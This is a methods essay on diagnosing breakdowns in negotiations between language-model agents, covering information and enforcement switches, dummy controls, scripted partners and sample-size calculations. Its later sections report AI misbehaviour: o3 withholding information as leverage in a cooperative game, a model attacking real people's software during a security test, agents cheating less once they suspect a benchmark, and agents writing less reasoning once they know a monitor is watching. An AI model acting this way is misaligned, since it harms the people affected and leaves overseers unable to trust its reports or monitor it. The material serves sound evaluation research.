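Cosentino and colleagues looked more closely at agents that know something useful and don't use it. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had its own private weights for these terms. In some conditions, an agent's prompt also included a ranked list of what the other side cared about and advice to demand something in return for every concession. A score of 0 is the worst contract an agent's limits allow, and 1 is its ideal contract.

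| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The seller's private reasoning shows that it understood the list, and more than 70% of the beliefs that informed buyers had stated by the middle of the talks were correct. But sellers used the list to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who conceded didn't get a higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

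Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write a plan before each offer, naming one thing to give and one to ask for. Individual offers became tidier, but the deals were no more efficient. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but neither built on the other. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

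That rise may be noise. The study includes two runs of 100 negotiations with no lists and no plans. Talks failed in 13% of negotiations in the first run and 5% in the second. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, informing the seller again helped the buyer, but the failure rate was 10%, compared with 11% when neither side had a list. The evidence that agents don't profit from what they know is therefore much stronger than any evidence about breakdowns.

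The 14% in the last row isn't a true residual either. A deal was always possible, since the two sides' permitted ranges overlapped on every term, but the lists covered only priorities, and neither side could see the other's limits. A seller might not have known, for example, that the buyer could pay at most $45,000.

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models can work out what a partner wants but can't turn this into a strategy. Another possible explanation is that developers train these models to be helpful, and an obliging seller would give way without asking for anything back, however well it understood the game. A breakdown is also ambiguous, because the agent may have been unable to reach a deal or unwilling to. Three further tests can help distinguish inability from unwillingness.

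### Asking for the best deal outside the negotiation

The experimenter can give a fresh copy of the agent the rules and both sides' payoffs, with no partner to talk to, and ask it three questions. Does any deal leave both sides better off than no deal? Which deal creates the largest total payoff? What would each side get if B refused the 60–40 split? The experimenter should use a separate copy because asking the agent these questions during a negotiation could change what it does next.

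Some of the cases should have no good deal, because otherwise a model that always says "yes" will look competent. But refusing bad deals doesn't prove that a model can tell them from good ones. In the 600 *TERMS-Bench* episodes with no workable price, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal and the other did so once. However, the share of these episodes that the model itself ended ranged from 6% to 100% across models. In the rest, the counterpart walked away or the rounds ran out.

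If the copy can't find a good deal when it has all the numbers, inability is enough to explain the breakdown. But the agent might still have refused a good deal if it had found one. The experimenter can check by giving the agent the best deal before the talks start. If breakdowns then disappear, the agent was having trouble finding the deal.

If the copy finds the deal, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may have been unwilling to agree, or it may lose track of things during a long conversation that it can work out in a single step. One way to check is to give it more time to think. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model divide a set of items that each side valued differently. Both sides submitted secret claims at the end and got nothing if the claims conflicted. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 32.3 with its reasoning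 mode off and 87.9 with it on, while Claude 4 rose only from 90.1 to 94.4. If a model's failures mostly vanish when it can think for longer, they probably came from inability.

However, the score also drops when a model breaks the format rules, so part of GPT-5's gain may be unrelated to bargaining. Longer reasoning can also change what an agent tries to do. A model that reasons longer may notice that it could hold out for more, so its breakdown rate could rise even as its understanding improves.

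### Replacing the partner with a script

The next test replaces the partner with a script that accepts any offer giving it at least a quarter of the gain from a deal. In the example the gain is 40 points, so a script playing A would accept 50 or more, and a script playing B would accept 30 or more. Either script would accept a 60–40 or a 50–50 split. The agent's instructions should not include the script's rule, or the agent will offer only the minimum.

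If A and B keep failing with each other but both reach deals with the script, each can make an acceptable offer and is willing to accept one. They fail together because their demands conflict or because they run out of time. Doubling the message limit separates these two explanations. Agents that were still moving towards each other should now reach a deal, while agents with conflicting ideas of fairness should still fail. If an agent fails even with the script, the experimenter can look at its offers. An agent that never asks for less than 90 is greedy or stubborn. An agent whose offers vary erratically, or that forgets what the script has already accepted, is more likely to be confused.

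B may be hostile even if it makes a deal with the script. A spiteful B that refused 60–40 might still take 50–50 from the script, because by refusing it would lose 30 points and A would lose only 10. It would refuse only if it valued each point A lost at more than three of its own.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used scripts to separate ability from willingness in teamwork rather than bargaining. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from one another to complete tasks. Sending a piece costs the sender nothing and earns it nothing, and the instructions tell everyone to cooperate and maximise total revenue. In one version, a program makes all the requests, so an agent mainly decides whether to send what others request. In another, a program answers every request, so an agent only has to ask for the right pieces and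 submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the number under perfect play for five of the eight models, all from 2025.

| Model | Ordinary game | Program makes the requests (tests willingness) | Program answers the requests (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
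| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

In the ordinary game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both look like poor team players. The scripts show that o3 could do the work but didn't share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but couldn't do the work. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both sharing and doing the work.

The model o3-mini did far worse when a program made the requests than in the ordinary game, although having the program do part of the work should have helped. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6% of the requests it received, which doesn't look like withholding. The program asks every holder of every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many requests badly. A script that behaves unlike any normal partner can create the failure it is meant to measure, so its messages should resemble a real partner's.

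### Letting the agent choose alone

The most direct test of hostility involves no bargaining. The agent chooses between two outcomes that give it the same number of points but give the other side different numbers. Nobody can refuse, retaliate or make a better offer later, so the agent has no strategic reason to prefer the outcome that is worse for the other side.

One such choice isn't enough, because an agent that dislikes unequal results will also lower the other side's score when the other side is ahead. The table therefore includes one choice where the other side could fall behind and another where it could get ahead. The last row gives B the same two outcomes it faced when A offered 60–40.

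| Options (own points, other side's points) | Cares only about its own points | Dislikes unequal results | Wants the other side to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40, or 40 and 10 | Either | First | Second |
| 40 and 70, or 40 and 40 | Either | Second | Second |
| 40 and 60, or 20 and 40 | First | First | Second, if the hostility is strong |

An agent that wants everyone to do well would take the first option each time. The experimenter should repeat each choice many times and swap the order of the options, since an agent with no preference may pick whichever is listed first.

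The last row connects this test to the breakdown. If B takes 20 and 40 when it chooses alone, it prefers that outcome, which is enough to explain its refusal in the negotiation. If B takes 40 and 60 alone but refused the same split from A, it isn't hostile enough for that to explain the refusal. It may have been holding out for a better offer or objecting to how A made this one.

The strength of the hostility matters as much as its presence. An agent that picks 40 points for itself and 10 for the other side over 40 each may do so only because it loses nothing. To measure how much it would give up, the experimenter can lower the agent's own points in the harmful option from 40 to 39, then 35, then 20. If the agent still picks that option at 39 but not at 35, it would give up fewer than 5 points to make the other side lose 30. Hostility that weak can't explain why it gave up 20 points to make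 A lose 20.

An agent may also become hostile during the talks. After ten messages of insults or broken promises, it might accept a loss to punish a partner it would have treated well at the start. The experimenter can test this by giving the same choices to copies of the agent restored from the point of refusal, with the conversation still in view. If only these copies harm the other side, the hostility is a response to the partner's behaviour, and replacing the partner may be enough to fix it. But a model may recognise a bare choice between two payoffs as a test of its values and give the answer its developers would like, so a kind choice is weaker evidence than a cruel one.

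### When the instructions read as a contest

An agent can harm the other side because of how it interprets its instructions. "Get the best result against your opponent" could mean maximizing the agent's own points or maximizing its lead over the opponent. An agent that takes the second meaning will subtract the other side's points from its own, as a spiteful agent would, so it will make the same choices in every row of the table above.

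Models may also treat a task as a contest or a market when the instructions tell them to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues read the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes, and in one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". None of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 contained such plans. The rules did not reward trading, since every agent could give its pieces away without penalty.

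Telling o3 the best policy, which includes sending what others ask for, raised its output by 82.6%. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece raised it by 190.7%, to about half the output of perfect play. A task pays $10,000 and needs four pieces, so a piece is worth roughly $2,500 to the agent that receives it. An agent that sends a piece for $1,000 can't value each dollar the other agent loses at much more than 40 cents. Much of o3's withholding was therefore closer to bargaining for a return than to a strong preference for others to fail.

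A version that hid the other agents' revenues raised o3's output by only 22.1%. It also removed public messages and the agent's memory of its own earlier thoughts, so the small gain doesn't show how much comparing revenues mattered. The same version lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because the model had used the public information to coordinate.

For a negotiation, the experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed and vary only the wording. One version would tell the agent to beat its opponent, another would list the points, and a third would say that only the agent's own points count and the other side's don't affect its result. If harmful refusals disappear in the third version, the agent had interpreted its instructions as a contest, and its owner can fix the problem by rewriting them. If they persist, the model may be hostile regardless of the wording, or it may not treat the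 statement about points as true. A model trained on many competitive games could treat any score as something to win, and rewording may not remove that tendency entirely.

Sometimes the breakdown reflects a real conflict between the parties. A company that competes with the other side for the same customers may be better off if its rival gets a bad deal, so an agent that refuses a 60–40 split on its behalf may be doing what the company wants.

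## When do the switches give the wrong answer?

An experimenter can trace breakdowns to a cause only if there are enough breakdowns to study, each switch changes only what it is meant to change, and the agents accept the setting as described. If any of these conditions fails, the results from the eight cells may suggest the wrong cause.

### Too few breakdowns to explain

Language models usually reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models bargained with copies of themselves and agreed in all but 24 of 2,160 negotiations (98.9%). A switch that prevented all 24 failures would lower the breakdown rate by only 1.1 percentage points. Reliably detecting a change that small would take roughly 700 runs with the switch off and 700 with it on.

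The rules of that game made agreement easy. Both sides got nothing if the talks failed, so any profitable contract was better than none, and they had ten rounds to find one. An experimenter can make agreement harder by paying both sides more for walking away, by drawing hidden values from wide overlapping ranges, or by making one side pay before delivery.

After each change, the experimenter has to check that some deal would still suit both sides when all three switches are on. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer's value is 60. If each can earn 8 points elsewhere, the bargaining range shrinks from 40–60 to 48–52. If each can earn 12 elsewhere, the seller needs at least 52 and the buyer will pay at most 48, so no deal is possible.

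Weaker models would also produce more breakdowns, but less useful ones. The nine models fall into three tiers by capability, and about 23 of the 24 failures came from the weakest tier. Models in that tier also accepted a contract that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top one. Many of their breakdowns were probably mistakes, which no switch is designed to remove. Cutting the number of messages has a similar drawback, because agents that run out of time add to the residual.

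Picking scenarios because they failed in a trial run is also risky. Suppose 100 scenarios each fail 20% of the time, purely by chance. The experimenter runs each one once, keeps the 20 or so that failed and runs those again with enforcement on. About four will fail again, so enforcement will seem to have prevented 80% of the failures even though it had no effect. The experimenter can use the trial run to choose scenarios, but then needs fresh runs with the switches off to compare against.

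If delay reduces the agents' payoffs, the experimenter can also compare the number of rounds across cells, because that number still varies when almost every negotiation ends in a deal. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took 2.98 rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25.

### A switch can change more than its target

The information switch makes the prompt longer. The enforcement switch often adds a contract-writing stage, which gives the agents more time to talk. A lottery adds arithmetic. Any of these side effects alone could change the breakdown rate.

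For example, talk affects how models bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* removed free text and left only numerical offers. GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gain then rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for some Google models shifted towards sellers.

The remedy is a dummy switch, which has the same length and form as the real one but should make no difference to a rational agent.

| Real switch | Dummy switch |
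|---|---|
| The prompt states what the item is worth to the other side | The prompt states what some other item, which is not for sale, is worth to the other side |
| The agents write a contract and a program carries it out | The agents write a contract and a program only files it |
| The agents agree on odds and a program awards the prize by lottery | The agents agree on odds and a program draws a number that decides nothing |

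Suppose the breakdown rate is 50% with nothing added, 40% with the dummy contract and 15% with the enforced one. Writing a contract then accounts for 10 points of the 35-point drop, and only the other 25 are evidence of a commitment problem.

Researchers already use controls of this kind with language models. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing patterns that aren't there against one of about the same length that only asked for a clear, properly formatted answer. The second reminder produced smaller or inconsistent changes inside the model, so prompt length alone couldn't explain the first reminder's effect. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) used neutral padding as one of five kinds of background text in a prisoner's dilemma between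 two hospital managers.

A dummy can also go wrong. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, the placebo prompt kept the real prompt's layout but replaced its facts with empty text. The pilot version had a defect that destroyed the task, and the researchers had to amend it. In bargaining, a dummy might have a real effect. The students in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment often honoured a non-binding coin flip, so a draw with no official force may still settle the dispute. The experimenter should therefore run a few negotiations without any added text and compare them with the dummy cells.

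Giving each switch three settings (nothing, dummy and real) would take 27 cells. Using the dummy as the "off" setting everywhere takes only eight, all with prompts and contract stages of the same length, plus one bare cell as a check.

Dummies don't help if the model fills in details that the prompt leaves out. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, warns that models rebuild the whole scenario when one detail of the treatment changes. An enforceable contract may lead the model to assume that the parties are wary strangers, while an informal promise may lead it to assume that they are old business partners. The experimenter would then be comparing strangers with partners as well as contracts with promises. To prevent this, the prompt in every cell should specify who the parties are, whether they have dealt with each other before and whether they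 will meet again.

### Agents that don't understand or believe the rules

If an agent thinks a binding contract can be broken, turning enforcement on won't change its behaviour, and the experimenter may wrongly rule out a commitment problem. Researchers often guard against this by quizzing the agent about the rules.

Agents that correctly answer easy questions about the rules may still be unable to use them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of agents pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. Five models answered 3,600 questions about facts such as the group's target and the probability of disaster, and got every one right. But the answers were numbers printed in the prompt, so the paper takes the scores as evidence only that the agents read the rules, not that they could use them.

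Models make more mistakes on harder questions about a game. *Indirect tipping* (2026) quizzed four models about a repeated game. All four correctly gave the lowest and highest payoffs, but Llama worked out the payoff for a given pair of moves correctly only 82% of the time. When asked how often a player had made a certain move, Llama was right 68% of the time and Qwen 76%. An agent that miscounts moves could misjudge whether its partner has kept its promises.

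For the enforcement switch, a good question is what happens after a breach. In the earlier example, the seller receives 60 points for a report that costs 40 to write. If there is also a penalty of 50 for not delivering, the experimenter can ask how many points the seller will gain by keeping the money and writing nothing. The answer is 10, which doesn't appear in the prompt and is less than the 20 from delivering.

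An agent may answer correctly and still not act on its answer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated reruns, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Similarly, an agent could say that a contract is binding and then bargain as if it weren't.

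An experimenter can better estimate the belief an agent acts on by giving it a choice with points at stake. Suppose the other side owes the agent 60 points under a signed contract, and the experimenter offers to buy that claim. An agent that is certain of payment should refuse anything below 60. If an agent that doesn't mind risk will sell for as little as 45, it is treating the contract as about 75% reliable, so enforcement is only partly on.

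Making the enforcement real inside the environment also helps. In the simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built, agents make and answer offers through software commands and use a separate command to send messages, so a price mentioned in a message commits nobody, while an accepted offer is recorded. An experimenter could extend this so that accepting a contract moves the points into escrow and each agent can check its balance. A few practice rounds in which one side breaks a contract and loses points would then show the agents that the penalty works. The cells with enforcement off need the same number of practice rounds, or the switch will also change how much practice the agents get.

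### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, AISI found that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

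The frequency may well carry over to bargaining. A negotiation over 100 points with made-up costs looks at least as artificial as most safety tests, so a model of this kind will probably suspect a test. But the 96% comes from one model in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. The figure also doesn't show what the model did differently. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's own report on the model, which gives the share of test conversations where suspicion shaped a choice (43%) but little detail on how much or in which direction behaviour changed.

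Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI agents that run into warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to the prompt for a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

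What an agent thinks the experimenter is looking for may therefore matter more than whether it suspects a test. An agent may keep promises it would otherwise break if it suspects a test of honesty, or hold out for more if it suspects a test of negotiating skill. If it decides the other side isn't real, it may feel free to cheat, as Mythos 5 did when it reasoned that its targets were simulated.

A switch can mislead if it also changes how strongly the agents suspect they are being tested. Suppose a seller is paid in advance and nothing makes it deliver. That looks like a test of honesty, so the seller delivers, and buyers that expect this pay without hesitation. With enforcement on, the seller has no reason to cheat, and the scenario looks like ordinary business. The experimenter would find few breakdowns in either cell and miss a commitment problem that would appear in real use. Suspicion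 that changed behaviour equally in all eight cells would do little harm to comparisons between them, unless it pushed the breakdown rate close to zero.

To check whether the agents' guesses about the experiment's purpose drive the result, the experimenter can run the key cells three times, once without mentioning a test, once telling the agents that it measures honesty, and once telling them that it measures bargaining skill. If enforcement removes about the same number of breakdowns each time, those guesses probably don't drive the result.

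The experimenter can also make the scenarios more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has a new model continue real user conversations with identifying details removed. A company could similarly build scenarios from its purchasing agents' past negotiations, although it would have to assign the other side a reservation value because it wouldn't know the real one.

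Reading the agents' reasoning for signs of suspicion is less reliable. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a model to grade each transcript from 1 (no sign that the agent thinks it is in a test) to 7 (suspicion is prominent and clearly shapes the answer). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such grades give only a lower bound on suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The gap between what models think and what they write may be widening. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed six-minute problems. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings,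 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Models may also recognise a famous experiment and give the textbook result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language-model agents and found that some well-known effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game are at least as well known. Experimenters can change the story and the numbers while keeping the payoffs in the same order, so that an agent has to work out what to do.

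### One model, one partner, one wording

Most of the experiments described so far use self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself. Self-play is inexpensive to run and makes clear which model produced the result, but the copies' shared habits may fit together in a way that two different models' habits don't.

Suppose model X demands at least 60 of 100 points as a buyer and at least 40 as a seller, while model Y demands at least 40 as a buyer and at least 60 as a seller. Each model always reaches a deal with its own copy, because the two demands add up to 100. If X buys from Y, both demand 60 and every negotiation fails. If Y buys from X, each needs only 40, so they agree easily. An experimenter who ran only self-play would find no breakdowns.

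Real models have similar but milder habits. In the self-play runs of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer received 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the researchers paired the three companies' strongest models with each other, swapping which model sold changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to another company's model.

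A switch can also affect models differently, so a conclusion drawn from one model may be false for another. In the haggling market of *Who Should Know What?*, with a six-message limit, full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's score by making its deals lopsided, but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83.

Bergemann and colleagues used a round robin, in which every model plays both buyer and seller against the others. With three models there are nine buyer-seller pairings, including self-play, and running each pairing in all eight cells gives 72 combinations. At 200 runs each, that makes 14,400 negotiations, slightly fewer than the 15,000 they ran. An experimenter who can't run that many could run all eight cells in self-play and repeat only the decisive ones with mixed pairs.

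The wording of the prompt should also be varied. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that a single sentence giving the model a persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect. The study of the two hospital managers presented the same information in two prose versions, as bullet points and as a table of labels and values. An experimenter can vary the presentation of each switch in the same way and check whether the diagnosed cause stays the same. If enforcement prevents breakdowns when the prompt calls it "escrow" but not when it calls it a "guarantee", the agents are responding to something other than the rules.

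### How many runs each cell needs

Two cells will differ somewhat by chance even if the switch does nothing. By convention, researchers want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the breakdown rates in the two cells are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of runs needed in each cell is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

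The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% convention and 0.84 to the 80% convention. To tell a rate of 20% from one of 10%, the experimenter needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 196 runs per cell. With 50 runs per cell, they would miss this difference about seven times in ten.

Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a single effect. To learn whether enforcement removes 10 points more when information is on than when it is off, the experimenter has to compare two differences, which takes four cells instead of two. Each cell adds noise, so the variance is about twice as large, and each cell needs about twice as many runs for the same precision.

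| Rate with switch off | Rate with switch on | Runs per cell for this difference | Runs per cell for an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 400 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 | 770 |
| 50% | 30% | 90 | 180 |
| 50% | 20% | 36 | 72 |

The full eight-cell design makes better use of each run, because with 50 runs per cell, each switch's average effect can be estimated from 200 runs with it on and 200 with it off. With 200 runs per cell, or 1,600 in all, the experimenter can also detect 10-point interactions between two switches, averaged over the third, if the breakdown rates are low. Detecting the 30-point interaction between information and enforcement in the invented example would take only about 75 runs per cell.

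These figures assume that every run is independent, but 200 runs of one scenario are mostly evidence about that scenario. Suppose the experimenter runs each of 20 scenarios ten times, and a fifth of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between scenarios. The standard correction divides the 200 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 71 independent runs. Using the same 20 scenarios in every cell recovers much of this loss, because a hard scenario then raises the breakdown rate by a similar amount in every cell.

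Testing many effects creates false alarms. Three switches have seven effects: one for each switch, one for each pair and one for all three together. With ten models, that makes 70 tests, and at the 5% threshold about three or four would look real by chance even if no switch did anything. The experimenter should write down beforehand which comparisons will decide the cause, as *Form, Not Content?* did by preregistering its plan.

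A cell without breakdowns doesn't prove that the breakdown rate is zero. If none of 100 negotiations fails, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Planting a cause to see whether the design finds it

Before paying for runs with language models, an experimenter can test the whole procedure on scripted agents whose reason for failing is known. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used a scripted opponent in a similar way. People and models played rock-paper-scissors against a program set to a fixed level of reasoning about its opponent. Because the researchers chose the level, they knew what a player would have to work out to beat the program.

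For bargaining, each script fails for one planted reason.

| What the script does | What the design should report |
|---|---|
| The seller asks the price that earns it the most on average, given what it knows about the buyer | Information problem |
| The buyer pays in advance only if a program guarantees delivery | Commitment problem |
| Each side fights unless it gets the whole prize, half of it in a form it can use, or enough money | Indivisibility |
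| The seller overprices and the buyer won't pay in advance | Breakdowns end only with both information and enforcement on |
| One side refuses every offer so that the other gains nothing | Residual |
| One side refuses 40% of good offers at random | Residual |

If the analysis gives a different cause, something in the experiment is broken. The software may count agreements wrongly, the payoffs may leave no deal that suits both sides, or a switch may have no effect. The two scripts at the bottom of the table should produce the same answer, because the eight cells can't be used to distinguish spite from error. These two scripts are also useful for trying out the follow-up tests for the residual.

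Scripts cost almost nothing to run, so the experimenter can repeat the experiment a thousand times and count how often the analysis identifies the planted cause. It is best to plant weak causes as well as strong ones. If enforcement lowers a script's breakdown rate from 20% to 10%, a direct comparison of two cells with 200 runs each should detect the difference in about 800 of the 1,000 repetitions. A much lower count would mean the analysis is wasting data. The analysis should also rarely report an obstacle in a script that has none.

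However, a script doesn't read the prompt. It can't misunderstand a rule, suspect a test or react to a longer text, so a design can pass this stage and still give wrong answers with language models. The next stage uses a language model whose private instructions cause the breakdowns, for example by telling a buyer never to pay before delivery unless a program guarantees it. The breakdowns should disappear when the real enforcement switch is on and remain under the dummy one. If they also disappear under the dummy, the model has mistaken the filed contract for a binding one. A colleague can choose the instruction so that the analyst doesn't know the cause in advance.
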